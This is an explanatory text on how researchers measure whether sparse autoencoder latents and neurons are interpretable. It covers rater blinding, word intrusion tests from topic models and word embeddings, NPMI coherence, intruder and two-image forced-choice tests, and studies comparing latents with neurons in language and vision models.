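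Seeing other judgments can also influence raters. Liu and colleagues had two researchers judge how plausible their system's interpretations were without seeing the system's scores or each other's labels. One researcher's pass-or-fail decisions matched the system's for 38 of 40 latents, and the other's matched for 37. If they had seen the system's scores first, they might have followed them.

Small details can also reveal a unit's identity. *SAEExplainer* hid the name of the method behind each explanation, the correct answers, and the ID numbers of the latents and questions. If the dictionary is public, a latent's ID number may be enough for a rater to find its page and read an existing label.

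### Raters who trained the dictionaries

Researchers often act as raters in their own studies because they are used to reading text split into tokens. They also recognize patterns that a newcomer would miss, such as base64, which encodes computer data as strings of letters and digits. But they have often spent months building the dictionary and want it to work.

If the blinding works, an author who rates the units cannot favour latents over neurons, but may still rate every unit too generously. The comparison may then remain fair even though the scores for both groups are too high. Bricken and colleagues claimed both that latents are much more interpretable than neurons and that latents are quite interpretable in absolute terms. A single author's blind ratings support the first claim better than the second.

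Outside raters can help in a blind rating study. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* recruited 16 students without specialised knowledge of the field through an online community and had them repeat the paper's scoring procedure. This works well for pictures, which most people can judge without training. But a student with no programming experience may answer "No" for a latent that represents one kind of coding error because the code is unfamiliar. Low scores from outsiders can therefore reflect the raters' lack of knowledge as well as the latents themselves.

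### When the page reveals the source

A rater may still recognise a neuron even if the word "neuron" is removed from the page. Latents are much sparser than neurons, so a page about a latent may highlight perhaps one token in each snippet, while a page about a neuron may highlight many. A printed activation density would be an even clearer clue. An author who has looked at hundreds of such pages would probably recognise the difference without trying. The SoLU study may have had a milder form of this problem. Both groups consisted of neurons, but SoLU suppresses small activations, so the pages for SoLU neurons may have had fewer faint highlights.

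Researchers can hide each unit's density from raters and show the same number of equally short snippets for every unit. They could also hide a neuron's weaker activations until it looked as sparse as a latent, but that would repeat the flaw of the SoLU study, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic when only its strongest activations are visible.

A blind study cannot hide how polysemantic a unit looks, because that is part of what raters are judging. Researchers expect neurons to be polysemantic, so a rater who sees a page mixing Korean text with HTTP requests may suspect a neuron and give up sooner. On the 2023 rubric, that could turn a low score into a 0, since a rater who stops before finding an interpretation gives no points. Setting a fixed time for each unit would help. Raters could also guess the source of each unit after scoring it. If they guessed correctly more often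 than chance even among units with the same score, something other than interpretability must have revealed the source.

A leak of this kind probably did not cause the gap between 0 and 12. Jermyn would have had to miss clear patterns in at least half of the neuron samples because of it, and the team published the neurons' pages for anyone to check. A leak could more easily cause a difference of one or two points, which is a reason to be careful with studies that find only small differences between dictionaries.

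## What did topic models and word embeddings already teach about this problem?

Long before sparse autoencoders, researchers working on topic models and word embeddings trained models that produced long lists of units and hoped that people could understand them. Both fields came to rely on a test in which raters see a handful of words and pick the one that does not belong, rather than giving an opinion.

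### The word intrusion test

A topic model finds topics in a collection of documents, and each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. The model treats each document as a mixture of topics, so an article about film finance might combine a topic of cinema words with one of business words.

Developers used to judge topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it wasn't trained on. They showed readers a few good topics and assumed the rest made sense too. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption on people.

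"Reading Tea Leaves" built each test item by adding an intruder to the five most probable words of a randomly chosen topic. The intruder had a low probability in that topic, so it was unlikely to fit by accident, and a high probability in another topic, so raters could not pick it out just because it was rare. Raters saw the six words in random order. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple" as the intruder. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words are unrelated and people have to guess.

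A topic's score, which the paper calls model precision, is the share of raters who find the intruder:

precision = raters who choose the true intruder / all raters

If seven of eight raters choose "apple", the precision is 0.875. Guessing gives about 0.17.

A topic can score low even when raters aren't confused. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, but the model had placed it in the topic. The topic therefore scores as badly as a random list of words would, even though the raters agreed almost perfectly.

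The full study covered three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, fitted to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed each set of items. The researchers removed proper nouns because raters in early trials needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge to complete the items.

The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best held-out likelihood. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the words in unseen documents ranked 852nd on average in its predictions, compared with 930th for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard model. But raters did worst on the correlated model's topics. Across all the models, those that predicted text better tended to have lower precision. Held-out likelihood, like the training loss of a sparse autoencoder,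 does not measure whether people understand the units.

The test itself may account for part of the correlated model's low score. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder could come from a topic closely related to the one shown, which would make it hard to spot even if both topics were clear.

They also tested whether the models assigned topics to documents sensibly. Raters saw the title and opening of a document, the three topics to which the model gave the highest probability for that document, and one topic to which it gave a low probability. They had to identify the low-probability topic. Raters did well on the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, and badly on "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. The correlated model again did worst.

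### A formula in place of raters

Researchers then looked for a formula that would give similar answers more cheaply. The most popular one rests on the idea that the words of a good topic often appear near each other in ordinary text. It is called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), and for two words it is

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂)) ] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

P(w₁) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, in a large reference collection such as Wikipedia that contain the first word. P(w₁, w₂) is the share that contain both words.

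Suppose "music" appears in 10,000 of a million stretches of text, "band" in 5,000, and both together in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, they would share about 50 stretches, so they occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts. Dividing log 20 (about 3.0) by −log 0.001 (about 6.9) gives an NPMI of 0.43. The scale runs from −1 for words that never occur together, through 0 for unrelated words, to 1 for words that always occur together. A topic's score is the sum or average over all pairs of its top words.

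The division matters because the numerator alone favours rare words. In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) compare two topics that both received the highest possible human rating, "cell hormone insulin muscle receptor" and "album band music release song". On a scale from 0 to 1, the topics scored 0.61 and 0.37 without the division, and 0.59 and 0.56 with it.

Lau and colleagues reused the topics and intrusion results from the 2009 study and had an average of 8.4 people per topic give new ratings of its words on a three-point scale. They also trained a program to pick out intruders using word statistics. The table gives the correlations between the measures, first for Wikipedia topics and then for news topics.

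| Measures compared | Averages for whole models | Single topics |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and human ratings | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.74 |
| program's and humans' intrusion scores | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| human intrusion scores and human ratings | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.67, 0.64 |

Many developers concluded from the first column that they could do without raters. But it is based on only nine models per collection, and averaging over 50 to 150 topics cancels many errors. For a single topic, NPMI was about as good as one additional rater, since one person's rating correlated at 0.62 to 0.63 with the average of the others. NPMI can therefore be good enough to rank models but give only a rough idea of whether a particular topic makes sense.

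The last row of the table matters more for the study of latents, because both measures in it come from people. Intrusion tests and ratings agreed only moderately on single topics. Raters gave high marks to a topic with "business", "company", "corporation" and "shareholder", but only a quarter of them found its intruder, because the topic also contained the stray word "loch". A single odd word can greatly lower an intrusion score while hardly affecting a rating. Raters considered the topic "choice, count, give, i.e., simply" nearly meaningless, but everyone found its intruder, "unionist", because it was so unlike the other words.

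### When the formula exaggerated

By 2021, developers had moved on to neural topic models and evaluated them almost entirely with automated coherence scores. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers that each presented a neural topic model and claimed better coherence. None had systematically tested that claim with people. The evidence that the coherence measure NPMI tracked human judgment came from older models, whose topics looked quite different.

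Hoyle and colleagues ran both human tasks on LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. They trained each on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles, chose the settings that gave the highest NPMI, and sampled 40 of the resulting 150 topics from each collection. Simulations suggested that the eight raters per topic in earlier work were too few to detect realistic differences, so they recruited at least 15.

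D-VAE was the clear winner on NPMI, averaging 0.256 for the top five words of its Wikipedia topics, compared with 0.156 for LDA. The human scores differed much less, with average intrusion scores all between 0.7 and 0.8 and average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. D-VAE scored higher than LDA on the intrusion task but lower on the ratings. A developer using NPMI would have reported a large advance over LDA that the human results do not support.

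To estimate how often this kind of mistake happens, the researchers drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool, treated them as competing models, and checked whether the metric and the human scores each showed a significant difference. They repeated this 1,000 times. When one set scored significantly higher on NPMI, the human scores did not support that result in 31 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the task and the texts. Even the best variant of another metric was wrong about a fifth of the time.

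One cause is that the metrics favour obscure topics. Raters said they knew the words more than 90 percent of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70 percent of the time for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc", "qtr" and "outst". These words often appear together, so the topic has a very high NPMI of 0.56, but raters gave it an average of only 1.6. The topic "medicaid medicare hospitals welfare uninsured patients" had an NPMI of only 0.13, although 96 percent of raters found its intruder.

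Part of this discrepancy comes from the raters. An accountant might find the earnings topic clear, and D-VAE's human scores rose substantially when the researchers removed answers from people who did not know the words. Another topic, which included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", describes property listings well, but only 23 percent of raters found the intruder, probably because few thought of that kind of document. Compared with the answers of raters who knew the words, the metrics still overstated the differences between models. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that both the automated and the human tests need rethinking, starting from who will use the topics and for what.

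In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and recruited ten philosophy undergraduates with training in the field as raters. Even with these raters, intrusion scores and automated coherence did not always agree, so unfamiliar words probably do not fully explain the disagreement.

The same study also tested whether topics differ from one another. Raters saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two similar ones. A model can pass every intrusion test and still contain the same topic many times over. A dictionary can have the same problem, since a rater who scores latents one at a time cannot notice that several of them are nearly identical.

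More recently, developers have used language models to judge topics. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) scores a topic model by comparing the words it produces for a document with words a language model gives to describe the same document. On documents for which people had chosen key phrases, these scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.68 with scores based on the human phrases. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) proposes a broader framework in which language models help assess both the topic words and their fit to documents. Language models have a wider vocabulary than a typical crowd worker, which may help with obscure topics. But NPMI also looked like a good substitute for human ratings until topic models changed, so a correlation with human scores on current topics may not hold for topics from later models.

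### Sparse word embeddings

Dictionary latents descend directly from work on word embeddings. An embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, often of a few hundred numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The individual positions in the vector, called dimensions, usually mean nothing to a reader. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) describes a model that correctly places "pear" near "mango" and "plum", but the dimension on which "pear" has its largest value has "action", "records" and "government" among its top words.

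They argued that people describe things with a few positive facts. Nobody stores the information that dogs lack wheels. They therefore looked for vectors in which most numbers are zero and none are negative, by choosing D and the aᵢ to minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − aᵢD‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ), with every entry of aᵢ at least zero

Here xᵢ is the original vector of word i, the rows of D are directions, and the entries of aᵢ are the amounts of each direction in xᵢ. ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of those amounts. The full objective is almost the same as the loss of the Anthropic sparse autoencoder, with words in place of tokens in context. The main difference is that this method solves for each aᵢ directly, whereas an autoencoder trains a network to compute it.

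*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied a similar method to four existing sets of embeddings, expanding vectors of 48 to 300 numbers into sparse vectors of 500 to 3,000. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used an autoencoder to turn each 300-dimensional GloVe or word2vec embedding into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushed each activation towards 0 or 1.

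All three teams tested their dimensions with word intrusion. They mixed a dimension's top four or five words with one word that ranked in the bottom half for that dimension but in the top 10 percent for another.

| Study and vectors | Chance level | Dense vectors | Sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 50 dimensions | 17% | 44% | 72% |
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 dimensions | 17% | 46% | 92% |
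| Murphy and colleagues, 1,000 dimensions | 17% | 28% | 86% |
| Faruqui and colleagues, four embeddings | 20% | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 20% | 23% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 20% | 26% | 75% |

Sparse dimensions did better in every comparison, mostly by a wide margin. This is good evidence that sparsity helps people recognise what a dimension's top words have in common. Researchers later made a similar comparison between latents and neurons.

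The absolute scores are much less dependable. When Subramanian and colleagues tested the method of Faruqui and colleagues, it scored only 28 percent on GloVe and 42 percent on word2vec, compared with 71 percent in the original study. Scores for dense vectors were lower too. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 highest-variance dimensions of each embedding, which may be easier to interpret, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random. The two studies also differed in their raters and in the length of some vectors. Subramanian and colleagues tuned their own autoencoder, SPINE, on an automated coherence metric from Lau and colleagues, but used the recommended settings for the rival method. That probably gave SPINE some advantage, though it seems unlikely to explain its lead of 33 to 40 points.

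Some items were also easy. In Murphy and colleagues' example, "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", a rater can reject "quickly" because it is the only adverb, without noticing that the other words are parts of a house. An intruder such as "garden" would have required more understanding.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that a unit is interpretable. In *SPINE*, the majority answer on the original GloVe dimensions was right only 23 percent of the time, barely above chance. Yet at least two of the three raters agreed on 76 percent of these items, and all three agreed on 22 percent. Independent guessing would have given 52 and 4 percent. The raters must often have had the same reason for choosing the same wrong word, as with "taxis".

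Here too, some researchers later stopped using human raters. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) builds the same kind of intrusion items but scores them by comparing the distances among a dimension's top words with those words' distances to the intruder.

### From word lists to latents

The intrusion test needs changes before it can work on latents. A topic or an embedding dimension gives each word one fixed value, so a list of its top words fairly summarizes its strongest responses. A latent may activate on only some uses of a word. For a latent that fires on "the" in mathematical prose, the top five words would be "the, the, the, the, the". A rater could easily spot any other word as the intruder without learning that the latent has anything to do with mathematics. Paulo and Belrose show raters whole snippets of text instead, partly for this reason and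 partly because many latents activate on several tokens in the same snippet.

Judging a dimension or latent only by its strongest values can miss what its weaker values represent, and the older studies largely ignored this problem. In the 1,000-dimension model of Murphy and colleagues, an average dimension has a non-zero value for 1,818 words, but raters saw only the top five. A dimension could score perfectly even if the other 1,813 words were unrelated to those five. The researchers could have listed all 1,818, because the vocabulary had only 35,560 words. Nobody can list every text on which a latent might fire, so a study of latents has to sample. Paulo and Belrose draw all the activating examples in an item from the same tenth of the latent's activation distribution, which lets them score weak and strong activations separately.

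## How do intruder and forced-choice tests measure a latent?

Intruder and forced-choice tests have a right answer, so they measure raters' accuracy rather than their opinions. A lenient rater can give a confusing latent a high mark, but leniency does not help them find an intruder. The number of options also sets the score expected from guessing, although experiments with images have shown that people can beat that score without understanding the unit.

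### Building an intruder item

Paulo and Belrose ran their text version of word intrusion on four TopK dictionaries, each trained on a different layer of the small language model SmolLM2 135M.

To build an intruder-test item, the researchers rank the texts that activate a latent by activation strength and divide them into ten equal groups (deciles). They pick one decile at random and take four texts from it, each 32 tokens long. They then add a fifth text, the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. The rater sees the five texts as a numbered list, without knowing the decile, and has to identify the intruder.

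The intruder has no activating tokens to highlight, and a text without highlights would be easy to spot as the intruder, so Paulo and Belrose highlight random tokens in it. They highlight as many tokens as the activating texts have highlighted on average, rounded down.

Suppose a latent fires on words for cancelling an event. The highlighted words in the four activating texts might be "postponed" in a football report, "called off" in a story about a wedding, "scrapped" in a budget speech and "cancelled" in an airline notice. The intruder might be a paragraph about tomato plants with "of" and "green" highlighted. The texts have no common topic, so the rater has to notice what the highlighted words share.

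A latent's score is the share of items that the rater answers correctly, averaged over the deciles. Guessing gives 20 percent.

### What people scored

People averaged 65 percent across 56 latents, but they scored above 80 percent on a third of them and below 30 percent on one in seven. The average rose to 78 percent when the texts came from the highest deciles.

Scores for single latents are imprecise because people saw only 10 to 20 items for most of them. Someone guessing on 15 items would get at least five right, enough to pass the 30 percent threshold, about 16 percent of the time. Some latents just above that threshold may therefore have no pattern that people can see.

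Accuracy falls as activations get weaker. It was up to 20 percent higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, but was still well above chance in the bottom decile. For the latents with the best overall scores, accuracy stayed above 75 percent in the lower deciles. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence that weak activations can carry information about a latent. The high accuracy of this top group is partly a selection effect, though, because a latent needs good scores in most deciles to be included.

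In another version of the intruder test, all five texts activated the latent, and the intruder differed only in how strongly. If a latent simply detects whether a concept is present, weak and strong examples should look alike, and nobody should be able to find the intruder. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model used in place of human judges, found a weak intruder among four strong texts 51 percent of the time. It found a strong intruder among four weak texts only about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Perhaps the weak texts were so varied that one of them looked odder than the strong one. Either way, many of these latents do not respond to a single concept in the same way at every strength.

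The authors rated the items themselves and knew that the intruder's highlights were random. They also saw each latent several times, so they could learn its pattern from earlier items, although they mixed the latents to limit this. People new to the task might score lower.

A high score on an intruder test does not show that a latent is monosemantic. If a latent fires equally often on Korean text and on HTTP requests, a rater can still find the intruder by looking for the text that resembles no other.

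| The four activating texts | How often this happens | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| all four show the same concept | 1/8 | 1 |
| three show one concept, one shows the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| two show each concept | 3/8 | 1 |

In the middle row, the intruder and one activating text both lack a partner, so the rater has to choose between them. The expected score is 1/8 + 1/4 + 3/8, or 75 percent, which is above the human average in the study. With three equally common concepts, the same reasoning gives about 56 percent. An average of 65 percent is therefore compatible with many of the latents responding to two or three clear concepts.

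### When the highlights give the answer away

Random highlights can let someone identify the intruder without reading the examples. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes this problem in an intruder test on proteins, with a language model as the judge. The model under study processes a protein as a chain of amino acids, much as a language model processes text as tokens. Each activating stretch of the chain is centred on the point of strongest activation, so its centre is highlighted, while the centre of an intruder with random highlights usually isn't. A program that picked the stretch with an unhighlighted centre would be right 80 percent of the time.

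The researchers avoided this by highlighting the intruder at positions copied from a real activating example that was not part of the item. A program given only the positions then scored 20.4 percent, almost exactly chance.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found the same kind of clue in a related test, in which a language model reads an explanation and decides whether the highlighted tokens match it. Chen examined stored results for 500 latents of GPT-2 and reconstructed the highlights from the test's code. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models and 50 percent for chance. However, the models rarely followed the clue in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer, so the presence of a clue in the data does not prove that a judge used it.

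Paulo and Belrose's raters could have used similar clues. Their task included noticing that real highlights tend to fall on related words. But random highlights may also look scattered, and raters could have used that to spot them without learning anything about the latent.

### Choosing between two images

The best-known forced-choice test comes from research on vision models, where researchers used it on the models' own units before anyone used it on dictionary latents. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a popular kind of synthetic image helps people understand a unit. A program makes these images by starting with noise and changing the pixels to make the unit respond as strongly as possible.

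Participants saw two sets of nine reference images, one on each side of the screen. One set strongly activated a unit of Inception V1, and the other activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and participants chose the one they thought would strongly activate the unit. Guessing would be right half the time.

Ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster. With no references they were close to chance, so they could not infer the answer from the two new photographs alone.

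A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also varied the reference images. Accuracy was 73 percent when participants saw a single strongly activating photograph, and 91 percent when they saw nine of the most activating and nine of the least activating. Three participants in the study said the least activating images were important to their decisions. After looking through the units one by one, Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and could not say why.

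*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine vision models. Over 1,900 online workers gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. Thirty people saw each unit. With photographs as references, all nine models scored around 80 percent, and none was easier to understand than Inception V1, which was by then almost a decade old. Larger models and larger training sets did not improve the scores.

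These scores depended on extreme images. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs in the middle and the same references. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so in a collection of about 1.28 million images, nearly 13,000 would activate the unit more strongly. Even in this version, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original test did not necessarily stay easy. People may therefore recognise what a unit responds to most strongly without being able to predict its behaviour on more ordinary images.

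### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) that people can do better than 50 percent on this task without learning what activates the unit. For example, if the least activating images all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph, knowing only that the unit is not a corn detector.

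To measure the effect, they took two models from the earlier study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B32, and replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These images provide little or no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50 percent, but scored 60 percent on ResNet-50 and 53 percent on ViT-B32.

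| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60% | 53% |
| Difference | 23 points | 27 points |

ResNet-50 has the higher published accuracy, but ViT-B32 scores higher after the subtraction. Colin and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare scores from this task across models only if they measure a separate baseline for each one.

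The reversal itself depends on how one makes the correction. Subtraction ignores the fact that a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. Suppose participants understand the unit on a share k of the trials and always get those right, and on the rest they do only as well as the baseline b. Then

accuracy = b + k(1 − b)

Solving for k gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 27/47 for ViT-B32. Both are about 57 percent, so the two models tie.

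The experiment therefore shows that a three-point lead may come entirely from the shortcut, not that ViT-B32 is more interpretable. The original ranking was also weak, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that most differences between their models were not statistically significant, and they had set ten points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

The shortcut might be weaker for dictionary latents. A sparse latent is exactly zero on most images, so no distinct group of images activates it least. Researchers would have to choose the inactive images some other way, and randomly chosen images would be less likely to share a theme such as corn.

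### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision models and tested latents that mattered for classifying images. For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the latent, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active.

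In the pointing task, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the latent to fire. The score compares the click with a heat map that they could not see. Let p be the share of the photograph that is cooler than the clicked point, and let m be the share that is cooler than the photograph's average heat. The score is

s = p / (2m) if p is less than m

s = ½ + (p − m) / (2(1 − m)) otherwise

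A click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest point scores 1. Suppose the latent fires in one small area, so that 80 percent of the photograph is cooler than average (m = 0.8). A click on a point hotter than 95 percent of the photograph then scores 0.875, and a click on a point hotter than 40 percent scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues designed this scale so that random clicking would score 0.5 for every latent, but the formula does not quite do this. A random click lands on a cooler-than-average point with probability m and scores 0.25 there on average, while a click anywhere else averages 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.35 in the example and equals 0.5 only when exactly half the photograph is cooler than average. The chance score still varies between latents and is lower for those that fire in a small area.

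In the naming task, participants wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same vector space, then scored how well the description matched small crops from the nine photographs, each centred on the point where the latent activated most strongly. Scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with crops for a different latent averaged 0.19.

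The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks on practice, attention and timing. The pointing results also appear in a short conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, which reports 228 participants and 1,677 trials per model for that task.

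| Model | Training | Pointing (%) | Naming | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the four newer general-purpose models are all less interpretable than the two trained on labelled images. The naming scores fit this conclusion, although the gaps are small. The pointing scores support it mostly in the comparison with ViT-B, which is the baseline for the reported significance tests, since DINOv3 and CLIP score within a point of ViT-S.

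The two tasks ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. Models whose latents fired in small areas tended to do better on both. The uneven chance level probably doesn't explain this, since it works against such latents in the pointing task. But with only six models, another difference between them could be responsible.

Each task also has its own weakness. In the pointing task, people may click on the main object in a photograph, which is often correct even if they have not understood the latent. In the naming task, CLIP checks whether a description matches the pictures rather than the latent's behaviour. If all nine crops show a dog's ear, "dog's ear" scores well even if the latent responds only to the texture of the fur. CLIP is also one of the six models under test, so its scores could favour its own latents. The researchers acknowledge that any such scorer has biases.

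### Confidence and accuracy

DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings of the six models, but it came last on pointing and second to last on naming. Participants were slightly more confident in their descriptions of its latents than in their descriptions of ViT-B's, although the descriptions of ViT-B's latents matched the pictures better.

The average confidence ratings are all between 3.38 and 3.68, so DINOv2's lead is small. The ratings also don't simply reverse the accuracy scores, since ViT-B came second on confidence and first on pointing. Confidence therefore seems to be weak evidence of which model has the more interpretable latents.

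Average confidence is a poor way to compare models, but within one model, a rater's confidence may still help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. In the nine-model study, participants' more confident answers were more often correct for almost all the models when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when the references were synthetic.

### Easy intruders and broad themes

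Suppose a latent fires on goals in football reports. If the intruder is a recipe, a rater only has to notice that the other texts are about sport. If the intruder is a tennis report, the rater has to notice that the others are about football. If it is a football report about a player's transfer, the rater has to notice that the others mention goals.

Paulo and Belrose choose intruders that activate other latents, and most of these intruders will be unrelated to the latent under test. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes an even easier test, in which a language-model judge must pick out one random passage mixed with nine of the passages that activate the latent most strongly. A judge that guesses would be right only 10 percent of the time, but nine strong examples make a broad theme easy to see.

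The protein study shows how much an easy intruder can inflate a score. Its judge found the intruder in 34.3 percent of all trials, while a simple rule that compared only the kinds of amino acid highlighted found it in 36.3 percent. In the 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other four stretches, the judge's accuracy was 15.3 percent, no better than guessing. The judge had mostly been recognising which amino acid was highlighted, with no sign that it used the context in which the latent fired. An equivalent trial for text would have four passages with "bank" highlighted in its financial sense and an intruder with "bank" highlighted in a passage about a river.

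Researchers have tried several ways to choose harder comparisons. In an experiment with 73 people, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used an intruder that showed a different concept but came from the same image class, so participants could not rely on the type of object. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of written explanations that includes texts where the latent does not activate but another latent with a similar direction does.

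Choosing intruders from latents with similar directions would make the test harder for a larger dictionary than for a smaller one, because a larger dictionary is likely to contain closer neighbours for each latent. A fair comparison would need intruders of equal difficulty for both.

An intruder test doesn't measure a latent's sensitivity, even when the intruder is well matched. Of the 17 protein latents that passed the intruder test, ten fired on at most 18 percent of occurrences of their preferred amino acid, even with fairly weak activations counted.

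## Are latents more interpretable than neurons?

People have generally found latents easier to understand than neurons, but the size of the advantage varies widely. In Anthropic's 2023 ratings, the gap spanned most of the rating scale. In the largest experiments, which used images, it was 4 to 9 percentage points, and in one small study of a language model there was almost no gap. Much of this variation comes from how researchers measured interpretability and what they counted as a neuron.

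### Three experiments with images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, separate from the pointing and naming tasks described above. Participants took the two-image test from the previous section, with nine strongly activating and nine contrasting reference images. Each person saw either 40 neurons or 40 latents.

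The latents did not come from a sparse autoencoder. The team used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with every entry of Z and D at least zero

Each column of D is a direction, and Z holds the activation of each direction on each image. The method does not explicitly penalize activations, but ruling out negative numbers tends to make Z and D sparse. The team preferred it because activations in these networks are never negative, while an SAE can learn directions with negative entries that the network could not produce. SAE training is also more sensitive to its settings.

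The team paired each latent with one of 80 neurons from 43 layers of the image network ResNet50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten latents from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the latent that was most often the most strongly activated of the ten. For example, a neuron might respond to both cat faces and cars, with cats in 180 of its 300 images. The selected latent would probably respond to cat faces alone, so its images would look more alike than the neuron's.

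In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed by elimination, as with the corn images. The second experiment therefore used contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones, or from a broader category if there were too few. The third repeated this design with 80 neurons from 11 layers of another network, VGG16.

| Experiment | Latents | Neurons | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
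| 1: ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 |
| 2: ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| 3: VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

All three gaps are statistically significant. The margin of error on each score is about 1.5 points, but it reflects only differences between participants and not the choice of 80 neurons, so it understates the uncertainty about each network. The gap grew when the team matched the categories, which suggests that the latents' advantage did not come from elimination. However, the researchers looked through the trials and judged that matching had only partly removed this shortcut.

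Latents from deeper layers were easier to understand, with correlations between accuracy and depth of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of latents grows with depth, but a significant correlation for latents and a non-significant one for neurons do not establish a difference between the two. Comparing the correlations directly, as if they came from independent samples, gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.3 for VGG16.

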